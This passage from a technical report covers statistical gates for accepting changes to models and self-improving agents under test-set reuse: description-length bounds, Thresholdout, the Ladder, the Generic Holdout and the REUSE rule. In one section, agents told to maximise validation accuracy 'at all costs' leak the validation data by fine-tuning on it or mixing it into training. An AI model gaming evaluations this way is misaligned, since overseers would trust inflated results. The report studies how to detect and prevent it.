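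The explanation that Bertran and colleagues test is that good machine learning strategies are short. Each time the explorer set a new record, another agent summarised its strategy in at most 32 tokens, about as much as a sentence or two. A fresh agent then built a model from that summary and the training data, without access to the validation set or the explorer's code. Such a summary has room for a type of network, an optimiser and a few settings, but hardly for the peculiarities of thousands of validation examples. If the fresh agent does as well as the explorer, the strategy probably owes little to those peculiarities. (A theorem on description length makes the argument precise.)

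The fresh agents matched the explorer at 38 of 41 records. The three failures were on ImageNet and CIFAR-10. In a separate test on six of the datasets, agents given a blank summary did only about as well as the explorer's first model, so the summaries were conveying useful information. One language-model strategy still worked when compressed to 16 tokens, but not to 8.

"Matched" is a loose standard here because it allows a relative difference of 5%. If the explorer's model is 94% accurate, a copy that is 89.5% accurate still counts as a match. The test can rule out a large optimism gap, but it would miss a gap of 1 or 2 points, which could change a gate's decision.

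Bertran and colleagues then repeated the runs with only one bit of feedback per submission, which told the agent whether its new model had beaten the best so far. On the second hidden set, the resulting models did as well as those from the runs with full scores, or slightly better, on all eight datasets. The agents were mostly choosing between quite different strategies, and one bit was enough to tell which was better.

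Each one-bit run allowed at most 50 submissions and seven improvements. On the five classification datasets, validation accuracy and accuracy on the second hidden set differed by at most 1.9 points. Part of that difference may be harmless, since one set can be slightly easier for every model. Even if all of it were optimism, it would matter little on the gene-expression dataset, where the first model in the full-score runs had an accuracy of 57% and the one-bit run ended at 75%. In the running example, the gate requires a gain of 1.3 points, so 1.9 points of optimism could decide whether it accepts a model.

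#### Agents told to overfit

In another set of runs, Bertran and colleagues tried to cause overfitting by telling the agents to "maximize validation accuracy at all costs" and letting them read the validation examples and labels. They also shrank the validation set for five of the datasets, in one case from 5,000 images to 200, and added wrong labels for two. At 38 of the 102 records, the validation result was more than 10% better than the held-out result, again in relative terms (for example, 77% accuracy against less than 70%).

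Some agents did this by fine-tuning their models on the validation examples, and others by mixing the examples into their training data. This is leakage, so the 38 records show what agents may do with hidden tasks they can read. The records don't measure the damage when agents see only scores or verdicts.

The advantage disappeared when a fresh agent had to work from a 128-token summary. Flagging the results that the agent failed to reproduce caught all 38 overfitted records, but also 6 of the other 64. A developer who suspects that an optimiser has gained access to the hidden tasks could use the same check.

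Reuse was harmless in the ordinary runs, where the agents saw only scores or verdicts and each validation set had at least 5,000 examples. The useful changes were also standard choices that another agent could apply from a few words. Edits to an agent's prompt may not be so easy to summarize. GEPA's 195-line prompt, with its notes on named tasks, would be hard to fit into 32 tokens. The language model may also have seen parts of the public datasets in training. Bertran and colleagues think this is unlikely to explain their results but can't rule it out.

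### Accepting every measured gain

The studies so far mostly test whether a long search ends with a good model, or whether a ranking survives. They don't count how many individual accept decisions were wrong. *BRIDGE* (Sunaryono, 2026) counts these errors, using nearly 10,000 decisions on real and synthetic data.

In a typical trial, the incumbent is a standard classifier that predicts "yes" when its estimated probability is at least 50%. The 173 candidates use other cut-offs or combine the classifier with two other classifiers. The naive rule picks the candidate with the best score on 1,800 labelled rows and accepts it if it beats the incumbent on those same rows. Separate reference data are used to check whether the accepted candidate is better. The main score is weighted F1, which combines precision and recall. The clinical results below instead use net benefit, which weighs patients correctly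 flagged against false alarms.

BRIDGE is also the name of the stricter gate that Sunaryono proposes. The table gives the false share (the proportion of accepted changes that are false acceptances) under both rules:

| Data | Naive rule | BRIDGE |
|---|---|---|
| 11 new datasets | 19.1% | 1.1% |
| 1,400 synthetic tasks | 20.7% | 1.7% |
| 12 clinical tasks | 20.0% | 0.0% |
| 39 supporting datasets | 12.5% | 0.5% |
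| 14 further datasets from OpenML, a public repository | 25.6% | 1.0% |

Under the naive rule, accepted changes with small measured gains were false much more often than those with large gains. Among accepted changes with a gain of half a point or less, 38% to 64% were false, depending on the collection. Among those with a gain above 2 points, 0% to 4% were false, and none of the 726 changes that gained more than 5 points was false.

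These errors arise within single decisions. Each trial redraws its data, makes one decision and ends, so no verdict influences a later candidate. One cause is that the naive rule selects and judges the candidate on the same rows. With 173 candidates, one nearly always beats the incumbent by luck or merit, and on the synthetic tasks the rule accepted a change in 1,323 of 1,400 trials. The other cause is that the rule accepts any gain, however small, without allowing for chance.

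#### How cross-fitting works

BRIDGE separates selection from judgement without setting aside a permanent holdout:

1. Split the 1,800 rows into three parts of 600.
2. Select the best candidate on two of the parts and compare it with the incumbent on the third.
3. Repeat this so that each part serves once as the judge, then pool the three sets of results.
4. Resample the pooled results 20,000 times to see how much the measured gain varies by chance.
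5. Accept a change only if the gain exceeds half a point in at least about 95% of the resamples.
6. After an acceptance, select the best candidate again on all 1,800 rows and deploy that one.

Steps 1 to 3 are cross-fitting, in which every row is used to evaluate a candidate that it was not used to select. The deployed candidate may differ from all three evaluated at the gate, which weakens the formal guarantee. On average, though, the cross-fitted estimate was only about 0.3 points too low for the deployed candidate.

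Sunaryono also switched each part of the gate on and off separately. In four of the five collections, adding only the allowance for chance in step 4 to the naive rule reduced the false share by 8 to 14 points, more than adding any other single part. On the clinical tasks, it tied with the half-point minimum. The synthetic tasks were the only ones where cross-fitting alone came second. So reusing the selection data explains some of the naive rule's errors, but ignoring chance seems to explain more.

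The stricter gate also rejects many good changes. Per 100 trials on the 11 new datasets, the naive rule accepted 59.5 changes that truly gained more than half a point, and BRIDGE accepted 24.9. A simple holdout, which used two-thirds of the rows for selection and one-third for judgement, accepted 13.4 and had a false share of 1.3%. Cross-fitting therefore gets more use out of the same labels. But it protects only the current decision. Once the result influences the next candidate, the 1,800 rows are no longer fresh for that candidate, however the gate divides them.

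In this study, 35% of the changes that the exact sign test accepted on the synthetic tasks were false when it used the selection rows, and 26% were still false with cross-fitting. This is probably because the sign test compares accuracy, while the reference data measured weighted F1, and a change can raise one and lower the other. A gate for pass/fail tasks doesn't have this mismatch.

The exact percentages deserve caution because the study is a preprint by a single author, who registered the plans internally and not with an outside registry. All trials on a real dataset also share the same reference data, so one unlucky reference set can affect many decisions. On a kidney disease task, for instance, all 133 changes that the naive rule accepted counted as false. The synthetic tasks avoid this problem because each has its own reference set of 100,000 rows, and the naive rule's false share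 on them was still 20.7%.

### Why rankings survive when single decisions fail

The ranking of models on ImageNet held up after years of reuse, while up to a quarter of the naive rule's acceptances were wrong even on a test set's first use. Both results make sense given the size of the true improvements relative to the chance error in measuring them.

If two ImageNet models differ on 7,500 of the 50,000 images (15%), the chance error in the difference between their scores has a standard deviation of about 0.17 points. Mania and colleagues put the progress from AlexNet, an early neural network, to the best models of 2019 at about 17 points of top-5 accuracy (which counts a model as right if the correct label is among its five best guesses). Luck and reuse could easily have reversed the ranking of two models 0.1 points apart, but they could not have produced most of that progress.

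The chance error in the running example is about four times as large, at 0.7 points, and the changes on offer are often tiny. Suppose the true improvements of the proposed candidates follow a bell curve around zero with a standard deviation of τ points, so that half of the candidates are harmful. If the gate accepts every measured gain and the chance error also follows a bell curve, the false share is

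arctan(0.7/τ) / π,

with the angle in radians. This gives:

| Typical size of a true improvement or loss (τ) | False share if the gate accepts every gain |
|---|---|
| 3 points | 7% |
| 0.7 points | 25% |
| 0.2 points | 41% |

The same model gives the chance that a particular measured gain is false. With τ at 0.7 points, a candidate that measures 0.25 points better than the incumbent has a 40% chance of being no better than the incumbent. The chance falls to about 10% for a measured gain of 1.3 points and about 2% for 2 points. This is close to Sunaryono's pattern, except that in the model a positive measured gain is never more likely to be false than real, whereas 64% of the smallest gains in one of Sunaryono's collections were false. Picking the best of 173 candidates would raise the false share in this way, because it inflates the measured gain before the accept-or-reject decision.

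The clinical tasks show that a naive rule does little harm while large improvements are available. With the same rule, the false share was 23.6% when Sunaryono scored the models by weighted F1, but 0.3% with balanced accuracy and 0.0% with F2, a score that puts more weight on finding every sick patient. The incumbent's 50% cut-off probably suits the last two scores so poorly that almost any lower cut-off brings a large, real gain.

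Most projects run out of large improvements. Early edits to an agent may add 5 points each, and a gate that accepts any increase will usually be right about those. A year later, the remaining edits may be worth 0.3 points, and the same gate on the same tasks will be wrong almost as often as a coin toss. This would happen even with a fresh test set for every decision. With a reused set, earlier decisions can also bias scores upward, and a small bias is enough to change the decision on a 0.3-point edit.

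Small test sets reach this stage sooner. If two prompts differ on 10% of ZayxShawn's 40 problems, the standard deviation of the measured gain is 5 points, so even a large improvement is hard to tell from luck.

### Evolved harnesses on new tasks

An agent's harness is everything around the language model: prompts, tools, memory and the code that controls them. Several recent systems let an agent rewrite its own harness over multiple rounds, but their reported results come from the same tasks that guided the rewriting. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) also tested one of these systems, Agentic Harness Engineering, on new tasks. The tests used three language models and Terminal-Bench 2.1, a benchmark of 89 tasks that an agent solves on the command line.

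When the system could use all 89 tasks and their automatic checks to evolve the harness, the average success rate on those same tasks rose only from 67.6% to 69.7%. The original harness reached 82.0% when it made five attempts at each task and kept any that passed the checks.

For the re-test, Wang, Zhu and colleagues evolved the harness on 45 tasks, chose the best version on another 10 and tested it on the remaining 34. The average success rate was 63.2% both before and after:

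| Model | Original harness | Evolved harness |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 63.3% | 64.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.1% | 72.1% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 54.4% | 53.0% |

The experiment is too small to support their conclusion that the system is prone to severe overfitting. With 34 tasks and two runs, each model made 68 attempts per harness. If the two harnesses gave different results on 10% of attempts, the measured difference between them would have a standard deviation of nearly 4 points for one model and about 2 points for the average of all three, even if every attempt were independent. The 2.1-point gain on the original tasks could therefore have vanished on new ones, carried over in full, or been luck from the start. The evidence for choosing between versions was also weak, because there were only 10 selection tasks, each worth 10 points.

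The same paper found much larger gains in games. On 25 games from ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark in which an agent must work out the rules by playing, Claude Opus 4.8 raised its average score from 43.3 to 77.5 when it could rewrite its harness during play. Chance is unlikely to explain a 34-point gain. However, the agent adapted its harness to each game separately, and the comparison used the best score of each run. The result therefore doesn't show that a harness evolved on one game would help on another.

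Smaller gains can also carry over, as they did for the embodied agent that edited itself at night, but measuring them takes many more attempts than the Terminal-Bench re-test included.

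## What should the gate reveal after each decision?

If nobody can read the hidden tasks, those tasks can influence later candidates only through the gate's feedback to the developer. The gate might report which tasks a candidate passed, its overall score, or only whether it was accepted. It can't reveal less than that, because the developer can see which version is in use. We can measure how much protection a kind of feedback offers by counting the different messages the gate could have sent.

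### Counting the possible messages

Suppose the gate's answers over a whole run can take at most M different forms. Ten accept-or-reject verdicts, for example, can take 2¹⁰, or 1,024. The developer can then arrive at no more than M different final candidates. With probability at least 1 − δ, the measured score of every one of them is within

√(ln(2M/δ) / (2n))

of its true score, where n is the number of tasks. Bertran and colleagues give this description-length theorem, which takes three steps to prove:

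1. Hold fixed everything that doesn't depend on the hidden tasks, such as the training data and the developer's random choices. Each possible sequence of answers then leads to exactly one candidate, so somebody could in principle list all M candidates before using the test set.
2. By Hoeffding's inequality, the score of any one candidate on this list is off by more than ε with probability at most 2·exp(−2ε²n).
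3. By the union bound, the probability that any of the M scores is off by more than ε is at most 2M·exp(−2ε²n). Setting this equal to δ and solving for ε gives the formula.

The developer's actual candidate is on the list, so the bound holds no matter how the developer used the answers. It is the same as the earlier bound for candidates fixed in advance, with M in place of k.

Dwork and colleagues prove a version that works for any test, including the sign test. If a test passes each fixed worthless candidate with probability at most β, it passes an adaptively chosen one with probability at most Mβ. This gives a sufficient correction for the earlier example of merging the worthless edits that happened to score well, where correcting for the 11 tests was not enough. The ten up-or-down answers allow 1,024 different merged candidates, so the last test should use a significance level of 5%/1,024.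 With 1,000 differing tasks, the merged candidate then needs a net gain of a little over 6 points instead of 2.7.

The theorem assumes that the developer learns about the hidden tasks only through the counted answers. Log files, error messages and running times can also leak information. Bertran and colleagues note that a language model that saw the test data during training can too. In their ordinary runs, they kept the validation examples out of the agent's workspace, so the agent could reach them only through an evaluation command.

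### Full scores and task-by-task results

A score on 5,000 tasks can take 5,001 values, so there are 5,001⁵⁰ possible sequences of 50 scores. The theorem then guarantees only that the error is below about 21 points. If the gate gives an up-or-down answer instead of each score, that bound falls to about 6 points.

Revealing task-by-task results is far worse. One such report on n tasks can take 2ⁿ forms, so the bound is at least 59 points however large the test set is. The bound reflects a real leak, because if the tasks are yes-or-no questions, the developer can work out every correct answer from a single report. An optimiser that relies on such reports, as GEPA does, therefore needs a separate hidden set for its gate.

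Written comments also reveal a lot. If a language model judges each candidate and adds a 32-token comment from a vocabulary of 100,000, that comment can take as many forms as a sequence of about 530 accept-or-reject verdicts. A developer may find "fails mostly on date arithmetic" more useful than a score, but the theorem can't give a useful guarantee after many such comments.

### Thresholdout

Thresholdout, which Dwork and colleagues designed, tries to keep numerical answers while revealing little about the hidden data. It uses a training set that the developer can read and a holdout set that the developer can't:

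1. The developer asks for an average between 0 and 1, such as a candidate's success rate.
2. Thresholdout computes this average on both sets.
3. If the two averages differ by less than a threshold, to which it adds random noise, it returns the training average.
4. If they differ by more, it returns the holdout average with noise added and charges the answer to a budget.
5. When the budget runs out, it stops answering.

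As long as the developer hasn't overfitted the training set, they learn from each answer only that the training and holdout averages are close. The noise provides differential privacy, which means that replacing any one holdout task hardly changes the probability of any answer. The number of questions that don't count against the budget can be exponential in the size of the holdout set.

Dwork and colleagues tested this on 10,000 training points and 10,000 holdout points with random labels. Their simulated analyst looked for variables correlated with the labels in the same direction on both sets, and combined 500 of them into a classifier. The classifier's measured accuracy on an ordinary holdout set was over 63%, although its true accuracy was 50%. When the analyst used Thresholdout instead, the classifier did not overfit the holdout set. In a second experiment, where 20 variables were related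 to the labels, the analyst still found a good classifier.

The experiment used a threshold of 4 points and less noise than the proof requires. With the proof's constants, answering 200 questions with a tolerated error of 5 points, 95% confidence and a budget of just one charged answer would take about 6 million holdout tasks. Dwork and colleagues say these constants aren't meant for direct use, so a developer who runs Thresholdout on a few thousand tasks is relying on the experiments more than on the theorem.

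In *The Generic Holdout*, Nakkiran and Błasiok (2018) point out that Thresholdout uses up its budget on bad proposals, the ones that fit the training data but not the holdout data. An automatic optimiser may produce many of these. For example, a prompt full of notes about particular training tasks would score much better on the training set than on the holdout set, and each such prompt would use up one unit of that budget.

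### The Ladder

A competition leaderboard has to publish scores, but it doesn't need to publish one for every submission. The Ladder of Blum and Hardt works like this:

1. Choose a step size η, such as 1 point, before the competition starts.
2. Score each new submission on the hidden set.
3. If it beats the best published score by more than η, publish its score, rounded to the nearest multiple of η.
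4. Otherwise, publish the old best score again.

Scores lie between 0 and 1, so the published score can improve by η at most about 1/η times. A list of the submissions that set a new best, with their rounded scores, is enough to describe the whole history. Blum and Hardt show that this list takes at most (1/η + 2)·log₂(4k/η) bits for k submissions. With a well-chosen η, the counting argument then bounds the error in the published best score to at most on the order of (log(kn)/n)^(1/3).

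The guaranteed error grows very slowly with k, but the cube root makes the guarantee weak for small test sets. With 2,000 tasks and 200 submissions, no choice of η brings the guaranteed error below about 26 points.

For practical use, Blum and Hardt replace the fixed step with one standard error of the difference between the new submission and the previous best. In the running example this is 0.7 points, about half of what the 5% sign test requires. They call this version heuristic because it ignores adaptive reuse and the number of tests. Even so, when they adapted the majority-vote attack to it, the published score rose no more than would be expected from the best of k random submissions. They also replayed 1,785 real submissions to a Kaggle contest on photo quality, and the ranking hardly changed.

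### Why "better than the best so far" leaks less

Bertran and colleagues reveal no scores. With their one-bit ladder, the agent learns only whether its new model beat the best so far, and the run ends after a fixed number of queries or improvements. Both limits must be set before the run, because choosing them afterwards to suit the results would invalidate the count.

The first submission always counts as an improvement, since there is nothing to beat. So a history that leads to the j-th improvement in a run of at most T queries is just a choice of j − 1 positions among the other T − 1. That gives

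(T − 1 choose j − 1)

possible histories. For the 50 queries and seven improvements in their experiments, with 5,000 validation items and the 5% error probability divided equally among the improvements, the error width grows as follows:

| Improvement | Possible histories | Error width |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1 | 2.4 points |
| 2nd | 49 | 3.1 points |
| 3rd | 1,176 | 3.6 points |
| 4th | 18,424 | 3.9 points |
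| 5th | 211,876 | 4.2 points |
| 6th | 1,906,884 | 4.5 points |
| 7th | 13,983,816 | 4.7 points |

Allowing for fourteen million histories only doubles the interval's width, because the width depends on the square root of the logarithm of the number of histories. When accuracy is near 100%, a sharper inequality gives a narrower interval. At 94% accuracy, it shrinks the last interval from 4.7 points on either side to 2.5 points below and 2.0 above.

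A verdict of "better than 50%" is also one bit, but it protects the test set much less. When each answer could easily go either way, 50 answers allow 2⁵⁰ histories, or about a million billion. When at most seven answers can be "yes", nearly all of those histories are impossible. The gap widens as the run gets longer (all figures are 95% bounds for 5,000 tasks):

| Submissions | Full scores | "Better than 50%" | "Better than the best so far", at most 7 improvements |
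|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 21 points | 6.2 points | 4.7 points |
| 200 | 41 points | 11.9 points | 5.5 points |
| 1,000 | 92 points | 26.4 points | 6.4 points |

These are upper limits on the error, but the third column doesn't wildly overstate it. With "better than 50%" verdicts, the majority-vote attack produces a gap of about 6 points after 200 submissions and 14 points after 1,000.

Even without a cap, improvements are rare if the submissions are all equally good, because the nth submission has a 1 in n chance of being the best so far. For the hundredth, that is 1 in 100. Among 200 random answer sheets, about 100 score above 50%, but only about six set a new best. With 2,000 questions, a majority vote among those six is 53% or 54% accurate, compared with 60% when the attacker can use all 200.

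A developer who makes real progress will set new best scores more often than random answer sheets do, so the cap on improvements matters in a productive run. A strict gate also keeps acceptances rare because it rejects tiny gains.

### The Generic Holdout

The one-bit ladder bounds the error in a score, but a gate mostly needs to limit the probability of a false acceptance. Nakkiran and Błasiok's Generic Holdout does this directly. The developer freely explores one part of the data and never looks at the rest, which is the holdout set. For each proposal, the developer learns only whether it passed a test on the holdout set. The run ends after s proposals or k acceptances, whichever comes first.

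If each test passes a fixed worthless proposal with probability at most p, the probability of any false acceptance in the run is at most

sᵏ · p.

When k = 1, this is s · p, the same as for s candidates fixed in advance. So until the first acceptance, adaptive reuse requires only the usual correction for repeated testing. Nakkiran and Błasiok explain this with a thought experiment. A scientist could list every proposal in advance by pretending that each one had failed and then choosing the next. The list would match the proposals in the real run up to the first acceptance, because every answer before that point is "no".

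In the running example, if the run stops at the first acceptance or after 20 proposals, a candidate needs 121 wins out of 200, the same as if all 20 candidates had been fixed in advance. This holds even though the developer can redesign each proposal after seeing the previous one rejected. The merged-edits example was different because each of its early answers could have been either accept or reject.

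Allowing further acceptances increases the correction much more. With s = 20 and k = 3, the formula multiplies p by 8,000. The formula is loose, since an exact count finds only 1,350 histories after which the developer might make another proposal, but that is still far more than 20. For many standard tests, the number of holdout tasks needed grows like k · log s, so it rises much faster with extra acceptances than with extra proposals.

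The count stays low because one of the two answers is rare, so the same bound holds if rejections are rare instead of acceptances. Nakkiran and Błasiok suggest that journals could hold back part of a widely used dataset and check each paper against it after peer review. If most of those papers were sound, the held-back data would last until it had caught several false findings.

The Generic Holdout uses the same counting as SparseValidate, an earlier mechanism from Dwork and colleagues that limits how often a yes-or-no check on the holdout set may come back positive. Both allow for the information that leaks even when only the decision is revealed. Sun and colleagues criticise earlier self-improvement methods for restricting feedback without allowing for what the decisions reveal. Their own gate accounts for this by dividing its error budget over all possible decision histories.

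### Release rules under attack

*Signed Compression Progress on a Sealed Audit is Goodhart-Resistant* (Mittal and Gupta, 2026) compares several rules for releasing scores. It studies a reward that an agent earns by getting better at predicting a sealed panel of test items. The reward is worthless if the agent can improve on the panel without improving elsewhere.

In their simulation, an attacker who never saw the panel made 8,000 queries about 200 items and used the released scores to choose its next changes. Mittal and Gupta measured how far the apparent improvement on the panel exceeded the improvement on fresh items. Their loss scale runs from 0 to about 4.6, and they counted the attack as successful if the gap was above 1.64. They ran it 20 times against each rule:

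| Release rule | Average gap | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Every score, same panel | 3.24 | 20 of 20 |
| Fresh subsample | 1.37 | 0 of 20 |
| Ladder | 0.00 | 0 of 20 |
| Rounded scores | 0.00 | 0 of 20 |
| One release only | 0.00 | 0 of 20 |

The zero for fresh subsampling looks better than it is. The threshold of 1.64 comes from the union bound for 8,000 models fixed in advance, which is very generous with only 200 items. A gap of 1.37 is still more than 40% of the gap under the naive rule, and a gate that overstated improvements by that much would be useless for small changes.

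The result for rounding doesn't apply to every attacker either, since the majority-vote attack still works unless the rounding is coarse. Mittal and Gupta's attacker probably changed the score too little at each step to change the rounded value. The case for the Ladder is stronger because its counting argument covers any attacker, but for 200 items the guarantee is far too weak to explain a gap of zero.

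The attack's success also depended on panel size. When the attacker received every score, the attack succeeded in all 20 runs on panels of up to 800 items and in none on panels of 3,200 or more. A test set of 2,000 tasks lies between those sizes, so its size alone doesn't justify releasing every score.

### What the developer loses

Decision-only feedback makes debugging harder. After a rejection, the developer can't tell whether the candidate narrowly missed acceptance or broke half the tasks, and has no failed examples to study. This kind of feedback would also rule out *SkillOpt*'s record of how much each rejected edit lowered the score.

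The agents in Bertran and colleagues' experiments lost little or nothing with one-bit feedback, but they had at least 20,000 training examples on every dataset, and many of their improvements were large enough to show up in a single bit. A developer tuning an agent's prompt may have a few hundred tasks and be looking for gains of 1 point. Reading failed attempts may then be their main source of ideas.

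A separate development set largely solves the problem. The developer and the optimiser can read its tasks, inspect every failure and compute any score, while the gate uses only the hidden set. No guarantee depends on the development set, so overfitting to it can waste effort but can't make the gate's decisions less valid. *SkillOpt*'s training tasks could serve as this set.

Moving tasks to a development set shrinks the hidden set, which raises the net gain needed to pass a single 5% sign test. Moving 500 of the 2,000 tasks raises it from 1.3 to about 1.5 points, and an even split raises it to 1.8. Moving 500 seems worthwhile for most projects, since that many tasks supply plenty of failures to read. They are less useful for measuring small gains. If two versions differ on 10% of the tasks, chance alone moves the measured difference on 500 tasks by about 1.4 points.

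The development set also makes the gate's verdicts more informative. If the gate rejects a candidate that gained 8 points on the development tasks, the candidate has probably overfitted those tasks. If the rejected candidate gained only 1 point, the improvement may be too small for the gate to detect.

The developer may still want to know how large the accepted improvements are. Publishing a score only after an acceptance widens the error bounds much less than publishing every score, but it still widens them. In the setting with 50 queries and 5,000 items, publishing each new best score to the nearest whole point would widen the last error bound from 4.7 to about 7.1 points. Dwork et al. and Nakkiran & Błasiok both suggest using a separate dataset for such estimates. If the developer consults it only once, at the end of the run, it gives an unbiased estimate of the total improvement, and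 the result cannot influence the candidates that the gate has already judged.

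## How many decisions can one test set support?

A test set's reuse budget is the number of decisions, and of acceptances, that it can support before it needs replacing. To calculate it, the developer chooses an error budget, such as a 5% chance of any false acceptance in the whole run, and divides it among the decisions. Each decision then has a smaller tolerance for error, so a candidate needs more wins to pass. The reuse budget runs out when the gate is so strict that it would reject the improvements the developer hopes for.

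### Dividing by the number of tests

The simplest method is Bonferroni division, which gives every test an equal share of the error budget. *Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) suggests it for self-improving systems when the number of tests is known in advance. With 50 tests, each gets a tolerance of 0.1%. The candidate in the running example then needs 123 wins out of 200, a net gain of 2.3 points instead of 1.3.

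If the number of tests isn't known in advance, test number k can get 1/[k(k + 1)] of the budget, so the first three tests get a half, a sixth and a twelfth. Each share equals 1/k − 1/(k + 1), so the first n shares add up to 1 − 1/(n + 1), and the total never exceeds the budget. However, later tests get much smaller shares. The fiftieth gets only 1/2,550 of the budget, whereas an equal split over fifty tests would give it 1/50.

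Wu and colleagues prove that both divisions keep the run-wide error within the budget, provided that each test is valid given everything that happened before it. Drawing new tasks for every candidate meets this condition, but reusing a test set does not. *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* (2026) gives a small example in which rejections alone break it. The hidden test set is a single task, drawn at random from N possible tasks. The first candidate can solve only task 1, the second only task 2, and so on, so every candidate has a true success rate of 1/N. If the gate rejects the first candidate, the hidden task can't be task 1, and the second candidate passes with probability 1/(N − 1). After j − 1 rejections, the next candidate passes with probability 1/(N − j + 1). If the first N − 1 candidates all fail, the last one is certain to pass. If a new task were drawn for each candidate,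 its chance would still be 1/N.

In the same example, each of the N candidates has a chance of exactly 1/N before the run starts, and the union bound over this fixed list is correct even though the later tests are not valid given the earlier rejections. A gate can therefore safely reuse its test set if it divides the error budget over every candidate that the developer might submit after any sequence of verdicts. The description-length theorem uses the same reasoning.

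### Listing every candidate that could come up

When the gate tests one candidate per round and reveals only whether it accepts or rejects, there is one possible candidate in the first round, two in the second and four in the third. A run of T rounds therefore has 2ᵀ − 1 possible comparisons. *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse* (Feng, Pennello and colleagues, 2022) represents these comparisons as a branching tree. Dividing the error budget equally among all of them limits the run-wide error however the developer uses the decisions.

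For ten rounds, the tree has 1,023 comparisons, and the candidate in the running example needs 128 wins out of 200, a net gain of 2.8 points. For 50 rounds, the tree has about a million billion comparisons, and the candidate needs 158 wins, a net gain of 5.8 points, even in the first round.

Most of this strictness is wasted on histories with many acceptances, which a strict gate will almost never produce. Only 18,424 of the possible histories before round 50 have exactly three acceptances. A gate that groups histories by their number of acceptances can give the plausible ones a much larger share.

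### The REUSE rule

Sun and colleagues turn this count into a gate for pass/fail tasks, which they call REUSE. In round t, after p acceptances, with K candidates in each round, every candidate gets the error allowance

δ = α · w_t · v_p / (C(t − 1, p) · K^(p+1)).

The five quantities are:

- α is the error budget for the whole run, here 5%.
- w_t = 1/[t(t + 1)] is the share for round t, so the run needs no fixed end.
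- v_p = 1/[(p + 1)(p + 2)] is the share for histories with p acceptances. Histories with none get half, and histories with one get a sixth.
- C(t − 1, p) is the number of ways to place p acceptances among the t − 1 earlier rounds.
- K^(p+1) allows for the choice among candidates. Each of the p earlier acceptances could have gone to any of K candidates, and K more are competing now.

In round 50, after three acceptances and with one candidate per round, δ is 5% × 1/2,550 × 1/20 ÷ 18,424, or about 5 in 100 billion. REUSE normally uses half of this for the sign test and half for a lower confidence bound on the size of the improvement, which it stores without showing it to the developer.

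The proof takes five steps:

1. Hold fixed everything that doesn't depend on the hidden tasks: the development data, the proposer's random choices and the starting system.
2. Pick any hypothetical history of decisions. It determines the incumbent and the K candidates of the next round without reference to the hidden tasks, so the sign test is valid for each of these comparisons. The chance of either a false acceptance or a wrong confidence bound is at most δ.
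3. Count the comparisons in round t after p acceptances. There are C(t − 1, p) · K^p histories with K candidates each, which is exactly the denominator of the rule. Their chances of error therefore add up to at most α · w_t · v_p.
4. Add these up over all rounds and all numbers of acceptances. Both sets of shares sum to at most 1, so the total is at most α.
5. The real run follows one of the hypothetical histories, so with probability at least 1 − α, it contains no false acceptance.

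Step 2 considers a history without assuming that this test set produced it, so the proof avoids the problem in the one-task example, where knowing about the earlier rejections changed the odds.

The proof assumes an independent test set and decision-only feedback, but it holds whatever strategy the developer uses. The shares w_t and v_p can also take other values that sum to at most 1, as long as they are fixed before the first decision. A developer who knows the run will last 50 rounds could set every w_t to 1/50, which makes the early rounds stricter and the late ones more lenient.

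### From error allowance to detectable improvement

A tolerance of 5 in 100 billion sounds hopeless, but the evidence required grows only with the square root of its logarithm. If the incumbent and candidate differ on a proportion d of the tasks, and REUSE spends half of δ on the sign test, Sun and colleagues show that the smallest detectable improvement is about

√(2d · ln(2/δ) / n).

The table applies this formula to the running example, with one candidate per round. It also gives the number of wins the exact sign test requires when the versions differ on exactly 200 tasks. All the figures in this calculation were calculated for this report and don't come from the REUSE paper.

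| Decision | Formula | Wins needed out of 200 | Net gain needed on the test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | 2.3 points | 119 | 1.9 points |
| Round 50, no acceptances so far | 3.5 points | 132 | 3.2 points |
| Round 50, three acceptances so far | 4.9 points | 147 | 4.7 points |

The formula approaches exactness only as the test set size n grows without limit and ln(2/δ) grows faster than ln n but more slowly than n. For 2,000 tasks, ln n is 7.6 and ln(2/δ) ranges from 5.1 to 24.4 in the table, so the requirement that ln(2/δ) be much larger than ln n is barely met at best. At these values, the formula is 0.2 to 0.4 points too strict.

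The formula does worse when the two versions are very similar. Suppose they differ on only 40 of the 2,000 tasks. In round 50, after three acceptances, the formula requires a true improvement of 2.2 points, but winning all 40 tasks would add only 2. The exact test can still accept a candidate, but only one that wins all 40.

#### How long 2,000 tasks last

We can also run the formula backwards. An improvement of size Δ stays detectable as long as

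2/δ ≤ exp(nΔ² / (2d)).

For a 3-point improvement and 2,000 tasks on which results differ 10% of the time, the exponent is 9, so 2/δ can be at most about 8,100. Without any acceptance, 2/δ in round t is 80 · t(t + 1), which is 7,200 in round 9 and 8,800 in round 10, so the test set lasts nine rounds. After one acceptance, it lasts only to round 3.

The table gives the last round in which a 3-point improvement is still detectable:

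| Acceptances so far | 2,000 tasks | 4,000 tasks | 10,000 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | 905 | over 600 million |
| 1 | 3 | 64 | about 526,000 |
| 3 | none | 14 | about 3,000 |
| 5 | none | 11 | 426 |

Doubling the number of tasks doubles the exponent, which squares the permitted value of 2/δ. That is why 2,000 tasks can barely support one acceptance, while 10,000 can support five with hundreds of rounds left.

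A candidate with a "detectable" improvement can still fail the test. In round 9, the exact test requires 127 wins out of 200, and a candidate with a true improvement of 3 points reaches that threshold about 70% of the time. To have a 90% chance of passing, it would need a true improvement of about 3.5 points.

Detecting a small improvement takes a large test set even in the first round. By the formula, a gain of 1 point requires about 10,000 tasks in the first round and nearly 49,000 in round 50 after three acceptances. A team whose remaining ideas each add 0.3 points will not get them accepted one at a time with any test set of ordinary size.

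#### Why acceptances cost more than rejections

In round 50, δ is 147 times smaller after one earlier acceptance than after none. The acceptance could have happened in any of 49 rounds, which contributes a factor of 49, and v_p contributes a factor of 3. With rejections alone, δ would not get that small until about round 612.

As with the Generic Holdout, a developer can therefore make many failed attempts but should limit the number of accepted ones. It is better to combine five 1-point edits on the development data and submit one 5-point candidate than to submit each edit separately. The gate is more likely to accept the combined candidate, and the history then contains one acceptance instead of up to five.

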